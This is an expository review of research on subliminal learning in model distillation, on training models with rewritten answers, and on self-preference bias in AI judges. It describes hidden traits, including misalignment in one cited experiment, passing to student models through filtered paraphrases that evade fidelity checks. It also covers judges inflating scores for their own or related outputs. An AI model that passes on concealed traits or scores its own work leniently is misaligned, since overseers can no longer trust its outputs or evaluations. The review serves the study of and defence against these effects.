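Subliminal learning appears most reliably when the teacher and student come from the same model, and Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), the theorem shows that a single, sufficiently small training step on the teacher's text, whatever its subject, moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's.

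A small extension of the earlier calculation for self-distillation, where the average push on the model was zero, gives the idea. Suppose that the teacher's parameters are $\theta+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the small change that gave it the trait, and write $g$ for $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$. The average push on the student is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta+\delta}(\cdot\mid x)}[g]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[g\,g^\top\right]\delta$$

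The component of this push along $\delta$ is proportional to the average of $(g^\top\delta)^2$. An average of squares can't be negative, so the push never points away from the teacher, and it is zero only if the trait leaves the probabilities of these outputs unchanged. This result holds for text on any subject, but it depends on the shared starting point, because the same $\delta$ would not produce the same trait in a model with different weights.

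The theorem covers only one training step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that it does not guarantee that later steps keep moving the student toward the teacher. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether they do in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The teacher learned the digits. The student started from the same weights but was trained only to match three spare outputs that stand for no digit, using images of random noise. It still recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The pull toward the teacher's skill was very weak, but it was positive on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed it, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

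A teacher that favors owls only because of an instruction has the same weights as the student, so $\delta$ is zero and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Most experiments, including the main one on paraphrases, use such teachers.

### Paraphrases by a teacher that loves dolphins

A model has less freedom when paraphrasing a sentence than when generating random numbers, because it has to keep the sentence's meaning. Gisler and colleagues tested whether a preference could still pass from teacher to student through paraphrases. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,000 sentences that avoided animals, on subjects such as microscopes and torn envelopes. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, served as both teacher and student. In one condition, they told the teacher that it loved dolphins, thought about them all the time and should imbue its answers with that love. A neutral teacher received no such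 instruction. They told both teachers to paraphrase the sentences faithfully and leave out their own views.

GPT-4o mini then scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They also discarded paraphrases containing words associated with the animal, which for dolphins included "ocean", "swim" and "fin". A second judge, GPT-5 mini, rejected about 2% of a sample that had passed the first judge, and the researchers found no systematic change of meaning in the rejected paraphrases.

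One student was trained on 10,000 of the neutral teacher's paraphrases, and another on 10,000 from the dolphin-loving teacher. Each student was then asked for its favourite animal using 50 different wordings, 200 times per wording. The experiment was repeated for four other animals. The table shows how often the students chose the animal being tested.

| Animal | Before training | After neutral teacher's paraphrases | After animal lover's paraphrases | Difference between teachers, in points (95% confidence interval) |
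|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | +19.1 (12.3 to 25.9) |
| Eagle | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | +11.1 (5.4 to 16.9) |
| Owl | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | +3.6 (−1.1 to 8.2) |
| Elephant | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | +2.6 (1.0 to 4.3) |
| Wolf | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | +2.1 (0.3 to 4.0) |

The effects are strong for dolphins and eagles, small for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. In an earlier draft, with a different paraphrasing instruction, teachers with a preference for dogs or flies had no detectable effect.

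The percentage-point differences partly reflect how popular each animal was to begin with. Relative to the neutral teacher's student, the share choosing dolphins was 56% higher, the share choosing eagles 59% higher and the share choosing wolves 62% higher. The wolf result is less certain because its p-value is 0.026, and five independent tests with no real effects would produce at least one p-value that low about 12% of the time.

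The neutral teacher was a necessary control because training on its paraphrases alone raised the rate at which the student chose eagles by 5.3 points. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that training on data from a teacher with no preference can shift a student's preferences. The confidence intervals in the table account for variation between questions but not between training runs, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

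A teacher that loved some other animal would have been a stricter control. The neutral teacher had no instruction at all, so the comparison also includes any effect that an instruction to be loving has on a paraphrase. The dolphin lover's paraphrases used "enjoy" eight times and "harmony" six times, while the neutral teacher's used each word once. These are tiny counts picked from a long list of words, and Gisler and colleagues considered such differences negligible, but they could reflect a slightly warmer tone. It isn't obvious why warmth would favour dolphins in particular, though students don't always pick up exactly the teacher's preference. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which used favourite colours among other traits, students sometimes picked up a similar trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

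### Sentences that insult the animal

Gisler and colleagues then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that attack dolphins, for example by calling them vicious bullies. The paraphrases kept the hostility, but the student trained on them still came to prefer dolphins. It chose them 52.5% of the time, compared with 34.4% for the neutral teacher's student. The difference was 18.1 percentage points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles, both close to the results with unrelated sentences.

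The teacher occasionally softened an insult. For example, it turned dolphins "competing violently for mates" into dolphins "passionately vying for mates", and the paraphrase passed the first judge. But the researchers found only seven such cases in the dolphin sample they checked (0.3% of the accepted paraphrases) and two in the eagle sample, too few to be a likely explanation.

The neutral teacher's students make the result less surprising. Training on thousands of hostile paraphrases didn't make them like dolphins or eagles any less, so the hostile content wasn't working against the teacher's preference. The student's task was mechanical, since it only had to reword a sentence it was given. Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that hostile content might block the effect if the training answers expressed the assistant's own opinions.

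A rewriting pipeline also normally pairs the new answer with the user's request and drops the original answer. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used more realistic material: Alpaca data paraphrased by a version of Llama 3.1 8B with a preference for tigers, with references to tigers filtered out. Another copy of Llama trained on this data still acquired the preference.

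### What carries the preference

Schrodi and colleagues, whose work Blank and colleagues summarise, offer one explanation. They traced the signal to a small number of divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. In a paraphrase, such a position might be a choice between "quickly" and "rapidly". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect disappears if training skips these tokens. That evidence comes from number lists, and Gisler and colleagues did not test whether it holds for their paraphrases.

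Blank and colleagues set out to explain how those tokens could teach a preference. While a model processes text, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, its activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers to them, called a steering vector, can push the model toward some behaviour. Blank and colleagues calculated the vector that best stands in for the teacher's instruction by averaging the change it makes:

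$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[h(s_{\text{trait}},x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the model's activations, $x$ is a request from the training data, and $s$ is the instruction that comes before it. A second vector, $v_{\text{student}}$, is the average change that training makes to the student's activations. As students trained on number lists, this vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's.

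They then left the teacher's instruction in place but removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from its activations while it wrote, and the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they dropped the instruction and added the vector instead, the student did acquire it. They report that a single vector also carried the preference for tigers in the paraphrased Alpaca data.

On this account, a vector that makes a model like dolphins also has side effects that depend on that model's particular weights. It might make some synonyms or digits slightly more likely. A filter can remove the mentions of dolphins but not the side effects. The student can reproduce the side effects by learning the same vector, which also makes it like dolphins. In a different model, the same word choices have no particular connection with dolphins.

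The account also predicts which traits will pass. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For four of them, including giraffes, adding the vector didn't make the model prefer the animal, and students didn't learn to prefer it either. Egan and colleagues had a teacher based on the same model summarise news stories, a task close to paraphrasing. Its preference for whales passed almost completely, but a preference for giraffes didn't pass at all. Something similar might explain why GPT-4.1 nano's students learned to prefer dolphins but not owls, but outside researchers can't inspect that model's activations to check.

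Other researchers dispute how much a single vector explains. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found a matching vector only in students whose teacher got its preference from an added vector. When the teacher got its preference from an instruction, students acquired the preference just as well, but without a matching vector. Blank and colleagues also say that the vector doesn't account for the whole effect. The two groups agree that the link between preference and text is largely accidental. When Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, which creates more accidental connections, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another.

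Hadley and Gultepe also cite evidence that paraphrasing a subliminal dataset destroys the signal. This can be reconciled with the experiments with dolphins and tigers if transfer depends on which model chose the final wording. A teacher's preference has side effects on the wording of the paraphrases it writes, and another writer who rewords them replaces that wording. Rewriting with an unrelated model may therefore remove the first model's hidden preferences, but it also introduces the rewriter's visible style.

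### How far the result reaches

Much of the evidence depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues found that number lists passed on preferences when they trained the student with LoRA, but not when they trained the whole model. Blank and colleagues also saw no effect from full training in three models. The prompt mattered too. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, one Qwen student named the wolf about 50% of the time when the prompt began with the standard instruction from its training, but only about 13% without it. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which doesn't disclose its method, so their result doesn't show whether training all of a model's parameters would have the same effect.

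A real rewriter's preferences would come from its training rather than from an instruction to think about dolphins. To test a trained-in trait, *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 Alpaca requests. A copy of the original model trained on these answers became 16.8 points more accurate at counting letters. A control copy trained on the original model's answers to the same requests didn't improve. So a trained-in trait can pass through ordinary answers, at least with LoRA, which this experiment also used.

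Animal preferences are a harmless stand-in for traits that would worry a developer, such as misalignment. In an experiment posted on an online forum in December 2025, a version of Llama trained to be misaligned paraphrased Alpaca answers, and a student trained on the paraphrases gave misaligned replies 5.5% of the time, up from 0.3%. This is weaker evidence of subliminal learning than the dolphin experiment because the teacher often changed the content despite instructions to preserve it. In one case, it turned advice to eat a balanced diet into advice to eat high-calorie foods for rapid weight gain. A filter removed that answer and others that scored as misaligned, but its threshold may have let through milder changes.

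Evidence for transfer between unrelated models is mixed. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) reports that normal-looking text transferred positive sentiment about subjects such as Catholicism and Ronald Reagan from one model family to another. Gisler and colleagues note that the filtered text still had some associations with its subject. A student model may have learned from those associations, much as OLMo apparently recognised Claude's style, and that does not require shared weights.

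### When the rewriter is the student's predecessor

Subliminal learning works best when the rewriter and student share their starting weights, and a lab that uses its own earlier model as the rewriter may come close to this. The two models are closely related if the lab goes back to the same pretrained model and repeats the later training with rewritten answers, but not if it pretrains a new model from scratch, even if both are called Claude or GPT. The theorem also doesn't cover a rewriter that has moved far from the shared starting point.

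Such a lab can't rule out the transfer of traits by checking that each rewrite is accurate. The dolphin-loving model's paraphrases passed a fidelity check, and the students trained on them still changed. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Before using a rewriter, the lab could test it with the same questions about politics or safety that the lab plans to ask the student. It could also compare students trained on rewrites by different models, as the experiments do.

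Changing how the student trains is a less certain safeguard. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* describes a method that penalises early movement away from the original model, then gradually lifts the penalty. The method substantially reduced the effect in language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and did so more consistently than paraphrasing. When Kitkana and Arora tried it on their digit reader, it mostly delayed the transfer, and the student still recognised 49% of digits.

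Testing a rewriter with questions finds only the traits that somebody thinks to ask about. Two newer methods look for traits that nobody has specified in advance. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes one, which searches for the instruction that makes a dataset most probable under the original model. In theory, this is the instruction the teacher was given. On number lists, the search produced an instruction that named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs. So the signal can be detected even if nobody can see it by reading, though the paper's main tests didn't use paraphrases.

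Egan and colleagues train the same model separately on several datasets generated by one teacher, then look for the parameter change shared by all the runs. Each task teaches different skills, but the teacher's preference should appear every time. Amplifying the shared change revealed the preference by making a student mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting a suitable amount of the change removed the preference without harming performance on the tasks. However, the teacher had the same instruction throughout, and the researchers have not yet tested traits that appear only under certain conditions.

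## Rewriting answers into the student's own wording

A developer worried that a rewriter might pass on hidden traits can have the student model rewrite the answers itself. A copy of the student has no hidden trait that the student lacks, unless the rewriting instructions introduce one, and it already writes in the student's style. Training on answers in that style often teaches a task better than training on the originals and preserves more of the student's other abilities, which is much of the reason for rewriting training data.

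### Why model-written answers beat human ones

In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) compared human answers with answers that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 wrote to the same questions. They trained two chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, on up to 1,000 examples from each of five datasets covering maths, coding and common sense. Training on GPT-4's answers gave better results than training on human ones for both models on all five datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Mistral scored 59.7% after training on GPT-4's solutions and 43.4% after training on human ones.

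Training on the human answers also did more damage to other abilities. Llama 2 solved 35.0% of the GSM8K problems before this training, 13.2% after training on human explanations of common-sense answers, and 37.9% after training on GPT-4's explanations of the same answers.

A common explanation was that models write out more of their reasoning than people do. Ren and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 for more detailed solutions to algebra problems. The average solution grew from 329 tokens to 452, but Mistral's score fell from 30.2% to 23.9%. They proposed familiarity as a further explanation, because model-written answers had much lower perplexity than human answers for both students, even when another company's model had written them.

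They then had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, and sorted the versions by perplexity, which measures how poorly the student model predicts a text. Training on the lower-perplexity version gave better results in all 12 comparisons, though sometimes by a small margin. In algebra, Mistral scored 30.3% after training on versions with an average perplexity of 2.1, and 23.1% after training on versions with an average of 4.7. An odd paraphrase may also be less clear or less correct, so familiarity probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

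Another of their experiments used something close to a rewriter that fixes only errors. The student answered first, then GPT-4 copied whatever was right and changed as little as possible of the rest. These answers averaged about 134 tokens, compared with 165 for GPT-4's own. Mistral learned about as well from them as from GPT-4's answers, scoring 31.4% against 30.2% in algebra and 56.2% against 59.7% on GSM8K. However, GPT-4 often left mistakes uncorrected.

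### Self-distillation fine-tuning

A method from the same year has the student do all the rewriting. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, wanted to teach a chat model a new task without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of existing abilities during further training. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), has four steps:

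1. The student receives a request $x$ and the existing answer $y$, with the instruction "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response."
2. It writes a new answer, $\tilde{y} \sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c,x,y)$, where $c$ stands for the surrounding instructions.
3. A program checks the new answer where it can. For a maths problem, it compares the final result with the one in $y$. If they differ, it restores the original:

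$$y' = \begin{cases}\tilde{y} & \text{if the final results match}\\ y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

4. The student trains on $y'$ in the ordinary way, seeing only the request, so the loss is $-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)$.

The table gives the main results for Llama 2 7B Chat, in percent. The safety columns show how often it responded safely to harmful requests, first as written and then with a jailbreak added, a string of text designed to defeat its safety training. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of text-davinci-003.

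| Training answers | Tool use | Maths | Coding | Safe | Safe under jailbreak | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 | 99.8 | 88.9 | 66.0 |
| Tool use, original | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 98.3 | 87.3 | 35.5 |
| Tool use, rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 | 99.2 | 94.4 | 67.7 |
| Maths, original | 31.9 in maths, 17.9 in tool use | 31.9 | 12.2 | 82.1 | 54.8 | 23.4 |
| Maths, rewritten | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 | 66.7 |

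Rewriting slightly improved performance on the trained task and prevented much of the loss elsewhere, though maths training left tool use at 17.9% with either set of answers. Training on the original school maths solutions cut safe responses under jailbreak by 34 points, even though the solutions contained nothing harmful, and rewriting them prevented about a third of that drop. Rewriting helped less with a coding dataset. The student's coding score was 18.3% with rewritten answers and 18.9% with the originals, and its tool use still fell from 19.6% to 8.0%.

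Some of the apparent damage may be a change of style. The safety test searched for particular words, so a student that had learned to refuse in different words could count as unsafe. The fall in GPT-4's preference from 66.0% to 23.4% may partly reflect terse answers, a style the student could have learned from terse maths solutions.

Yang and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten answers in the training data. As the share rose, the student forgot less and its parameters changed less. This fits the earlier calculation that when a model trains on its own samples, the gradient is zero on average. An SDFT rewrite isn't quite the student's own sample, because the student saw the reference answer while writing it, but training on it should change the student mainly where the reference supplied something new.

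### How a foreign style could cause forgetting

Correct answers in another style can, at least in theory, make a model give wrong ones. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, prove this for a simple model that chooses between two meanings, each with several possible phrasings. The model scores every phrasing and outputs the one with the highest score. It chooses meaning 1 over meaning 0 when

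$$\langle\Delta\alpha,x\rangle + \max_{a\in A_1}\langle\beta_a,x\rangle - \max_{a\in A_0}\langle\beta_a,x\rangle > 0$$

The first term is the evidence for meaning 1. $A_1$ and $A_0$ are the sets of phrasings for the two meanings, and $\beta_a$ is the model's preference for phrasing $a$ over other phrasings with the same meaning.

Suppose the right answer to a request is "no" and the evidence favours it by 0.5. The model then trains on a teacher who words every "yes" the same way but varies the wording of "no". If this raises the score of the teacher's "yes" phrasing by 1 and leaves the scores of the "no" phrasings unchanged, "yes" now leads by $-0.5+1=0.5$, and the model answers "yes".

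Reinforcement learning that rewards every correct phrasing equally creates no such preference, and in this model it causes no forgetting. The proof assumes a linear model that starts with perfect accuracy and no preference between phrasings, and it covers only a limited period of training. It shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how much it matters in a language model. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) reaches a similar result by treating reasoning as paths through a graph. A student trained to follow a teacher's path forgets its old one where the two conflict, while self-distillation changes only a small part of the graph.

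Experiments posted on an online forum in May 2026 found damage of this kind in language models. The experimenters trained several students with LoRA on other models' answers to the everyday Alpaca requests, then gave them 200 problems from each of four tests. Scores mostly held on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on a test of following instructions, but some students did much worse on the two maths tests. Removing the maths problems from the training data made no difference.

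Qwen models also lost ability after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are, so a weak teacher can't be the whole explanation. The experimenters tentatively conclude that the students had adopted a way of reasoning that they were bad at. Qwen models, for instance, normally set out their work with headings and mathematical notation, but stopped after training on a small Llama model's answers. Such a change would affect long maths solutions far more than MMLU, where the answer is a single token.

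Their best evidence that the training hadn't erased the ability is how easily it came back. They briefly trained each student on everyday answers it had written before that training. This usually restored most of its maths performance, although the answers had nothing to do with the tests. A few chat answers could hardly have replaced an ability that had been erased.

Perplexity, which Ren and colleagues used to measure familiarity, predicted the losses poorly, and this counts against their measure. Training on lists of numbers written by another model did much less harm than training on its chat answers, even though the lists had higher perplexity. Both findings can hold if perplexity is a fair guide only when comparing answers to the same question, where it mainly reflects wording. Arbitrary numbers are hard to predict, but they don't contain reasoning that a student could adopt.

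Changing the tone also did little harm. Students that answered the Alpaca requests in a pirate's voice, then trained on those answers, lost almost nothing except on the instruction-following test, where pirate talk directly lowers the score. The style that matters here is apparently how a student normally works through a problem, including its steps and checks.

### Training a better rewriter

In SDFT's first step, the student rewrites with the reference answer in view. This is a flaw because the student will later have to answer from the request alone, and it writes differently when it can't see a reference answer. *DualOPSD* (2026) compared students with a fixed copy of the same model that could see the solution. After 100 steps of training toward that copy, the students' formatting still differed from the copy's by about 0.8 standard deviations, averaged over nine features such as headings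 and bullet points.

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, therefore trained the rewriter as well. Their rewriting agent is a copy of the student that they train with LoRA and reinforcement learning. For each request, the agent writes ten candidates, and each earns the reward

$$r = r_{\text{task}}\left(1+\lambda_{\text{dist}}\,r_{\text{dist}}+\lambda_{\text{div}}\,r_{\text{div}}\right)$$

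The first factor, $r_{\text{task}}$, is 1 if the final result is right and another model judges the reasoning sound, and 0 otherwise, so a wrong rewrite scores zero. The term $r_{\text{dist}}$ is higher for text that the original student would likely write from the request alone. The term $r_{\text{div}}$ is higher for candidates that differ from the other correct ones, because a fixed instruction tends to produce similar rewrites. The two $\lambda$s are weights.

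The agent trained on 50,000 maths problems and then rewrote the solutions to another 50,000 for the student. The table gives average scores on maths tests and on general tests with the maths removed.

| Training answers | Llama 3.2 3B: maths | General | Mistral 7B: maths | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 45.2 | 10.6 | 40.5 |
| Original solutions | 21.8 | 37.3 | 16.4 | 32.8 |
| SDFT rewrites | 19.8 | 40.3 | 13.8 | 35.4 |
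| Agent's rewrites | 21.1 | 43.2 | 16.5 | 37.6 |

SDFT preserved some general ability but lost much of the improvement in maths. The agent kept most or all of that improvement, with less forgetting. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward for likely text, Llama's general score fell from 43.1 to 39.4, although almost as many rewrites passed the correctness check. A developer who only checks correctness could miss this drop. The drop also suggests that likelihood is a useful guide when the task stays the same.

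### Skill from the teacher, style from the student

A student can't gain a new skill by rewriting answers, so it may still need a stronger teacher. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the teacher and student write each answer together, a method they call TESSY. The teacher supplies the tokens that carry the skill, such as code and numbers, and the student supplies style tokens, such as "Okay, let's see".

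The student starts and writes up to 20 tokens. A small model trained to tell the two kinds of token apart cuts the text off where the style tokens end. The teacher continues from there until it starts producing style tokens, and the student and teacher alternate until the reasoning is complete. The student then writes the final answer alone.

The teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, the student was Qwen3-8B, and the training data covered 80,000 programming questions. The table gives the student's scores on three coding tests, in percent.

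| Who wrote the training answers | LiveCodeBench v6 | LiveCodeBench Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 49.6 | 25.4 | 18.8 |
| Teacher | 36.6 | 22.1 | 8.7 |
| Student, with the teacher's answer in view | 43.4 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Student, with the teacher choosing the best of five | 48.0 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| Both, alternating (TESSY) | 55.4 | 36.7 | 25.4 |

The student wrote less than a quarter of the tokens in the TESSY answers, but that share made a large difference. Style may not explain all of the difference, because some of the teacher's own training answers may have been worse. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, the alternating pair scored 11 points higher on OJBench than the teacher alone, and the teacher did slightly better only with a higher limit. A larger student, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gained about 1 to 2 points on two of the tests even when trained on the teacher's answers,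 compared with 6 to 10 points with TESSY.

A paper from October 2026 keeps the reference answer word for word and changes how strictly the student has to copy it. Ordinary training treats each token of the reference as the only right one. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, instead ask a copy of the student, which can see the whole reference, how likely it finds every possible next token. The student then learns to match those probabilities:

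$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,y,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the reference up to position $t$, and $\bar\theta$ is a slowly updated average of the student's parameters. If the reference has "weight" where the student might have written "mass", the student learns to prefer "weight" without learning that "mass" is wrong.

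The method gave a modest gain over ordinary training, averaging 0.6 to 1.8 points across four tasks, depending on the model. After training on tool use, the four models' general ability was less than one point higher than with ordinary training. Preserving alternative wordings by itself evidently doesn't prevent most forgetting.

### What the student's own wording can remove

Showing the student the solution can make its rewrites worse training data, even when all of them are correct. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied a 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek's R1. Its answers to a set of difficult maths problems averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". When it was shown a full solution, its answers averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such words.

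The researchers then trained the model on 800 of its own correct answers of each kind. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, was 54.8% before training, 51.0% after training on answers it had written unaided, and 20.2% after training on answers it had written with the solution in view. Training on the second set made it write as though it already had the answer. Those answers were also far shorter, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the missing expressions of doubt.

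This could explain why the student's rewrites did badly in the TESSY experiment. Huang and colleagues classify "wait" as a style token that doesn't help solve the problem, while Kim and colleagues treat it as a sign that the model is reconsidering a step. TESSY works under either reading, because the student writes words like "wait" itself before the solution is finished.

Another remedy mixes in tokens the student would have written without seeing the answer. *MIXSD* (2026) teaches models invented facts by building each training answer one token at a time. The model being trained writes some tokens with the fact in its prompt and the rest without it. Ordinary training taught Qwen3-8B all the facts but cut its average on five general tests from 72.2% to 46.1%. With an even mixture, it learned 97% of the facts and averaged 72.4%. When 70% of the tokens were written without the fact, it learned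 only 73% of the facts. Using a student's own wording doesn't guarantee less forgetting, since the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 8.6% when it wrote every token with the fact in its prompt and 14.3% when trained on the original answers.

Rewriting can also lose what made a human answer valuable. When Ren and colleagues had Mistral rewrite human algebra solutions, only 24% of its versions passed the check. On common-sense questions, they also had Mistral answer unaided and trained it on the answers that reached the right choice. It then scored 58.6%, compared with 68.0% after training on the human explanations, because many of its right answers rested on unsound reasoning. Training it on its own rewrites of the human explanations raised the score slightly, to 69.0%, so having the human version to work from helped.

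Checking the final result can't detect content lost in rewriting an essay or a piece of advice. In *RAFT*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) note that a model's rewrites can drift from the original meaning. They restore the original answer when its embedding is too far from the rewrite's, but such a filter can still miss a reversed conclusion.

The student's existing habits are even harder to filter out, because these methods are designed to preserve them. Yang and colleagues count it as a success when the trained model's answers resemble the original model's. Suppose a student ends 40% of its answers with a needless summary, and a developer collects human answers without any. Training on those answers would teach the student to stop. If the student first rewrites them and adds summaries at its usual rate, 40% of the training answers will end with one, and the habit will stay.

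The rewriting agent could strengthen a habit the student already has, such as ending answers with a summary, because its reward is higher for text the student is already likely to produce. The agent is also rewarded for variety, but that reward compares only the candidates' meanings, so ten rewrites that all end with a summary could still count as varied. Over many rounds, this might narrow the student's writing further.

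Rewriting answers in the student's own words therefore suits a developer who wants to add a skill and is content with how the student writes. Changing the style requires text from another source, and training on that text may cost the student some of its ability in maths. Training briefly on the student's old answers can restore that ability, but may also bring back the old style.

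## When the judge and the writer are the same model

A developer who rewrites training answers has to check whether the rewrites, or the student model trained on them, are any better. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so the developer often uses a language model as the judge, which may be the rewriter itself or a closely related model. If that judge gives higher scores to text in its own style, a student that has drifted toward the rewriter's style will score higher even if it hasn't improved.

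### Two explanations for self-preference

Self-preference is the tendency of a model acting as judge to rate its own or similar text higher than the quality warrants. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then choose between summaries without being told who wrote them. The models tended to favour their own summaries, and the researchers suspected this was because the models recognised them. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of people and other models 73.5% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after training on examples from 500 articles. Across many versions trained in different ways, models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly.

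Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler cause, which is that models like text they find predictable. They used a public collection of conversations in which people had chosen between two models' answers, and defined a judge's bias as

$$P(\text{judge picks its own}\mid\text{people do}) - P(\text{judge picks the other}\mid\text{people do})$$

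When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 as judge agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The difference between these rates, 0.52, is GPT-4's measured bias toward its own answers. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. People preferred GPT-3.5 Turbo's plain list, but GPT-4 chose its own, which began by explaining that a language model can't see the objects around the user.

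Most of the open models that Wataoka and colleagues tested favoured text with low perplexity, several of them more strongly than people did. Whether the judge had written the text usually made little difference. The researchers couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias.

The second explanation matters more for drift because a student trained on a teacher's answers learns to write text to which the teacher assigns high probability. A teacher acting as judge could therefore favour the student's answers without recognising their source.

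### How much of it is quality

A judge may also choose its own answer because that answer is better, or choose almost at random because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated these cases from favouritism in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse of two, then replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the alternative. Only a judge that favours itself should vote for its own worse answer more often than for the other model's.

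Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent bias exceeded this control. In a repeat of the news experiment, GPT-4 gave even more of its vote to other models' inferior summaries than to its own inferior ones. Some bias remained in larger models and on open-ended tasks. On everyday requests, for example, Google's Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers by 23 percentage points.

The direction of the bias varies too. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of answers that two other models had scored as equally good. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three favoured neither. LongCat-Flash, from the Chinese company Meituan, firmly chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43% for answers by others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, against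 a baseline of 42%.

Strong favouritism can still appear where quality is not in doubt. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judge models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, and then ran the tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as failing code by unrelated models. These errors were rare, since 97% of its verdicts were correct, but they mostly favoured its own code. When the researchers grouped problems by difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. On a medical benchmark with no such tests, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after allowing for its general leniency.

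Much of a model's preference for its own answers seems to come from their wording. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each pick 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated one another's selections. The researchers found no self-preference after they adjusted for the quality of the selections and the harshness of the judges, and excluded two judges that put most of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. But telling a judge that a selection was "your own" instead of another model's raised its rating by 0.3 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, whichever model had made it.

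### Preference leakage

A judge model can favour text it did not write. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues studied the inflated score a student model gets when its judge is related to its teacher, which they call preference leakage. The judge and teacher may be the same model, one may have learned from the other, or both may belong to the same model family.

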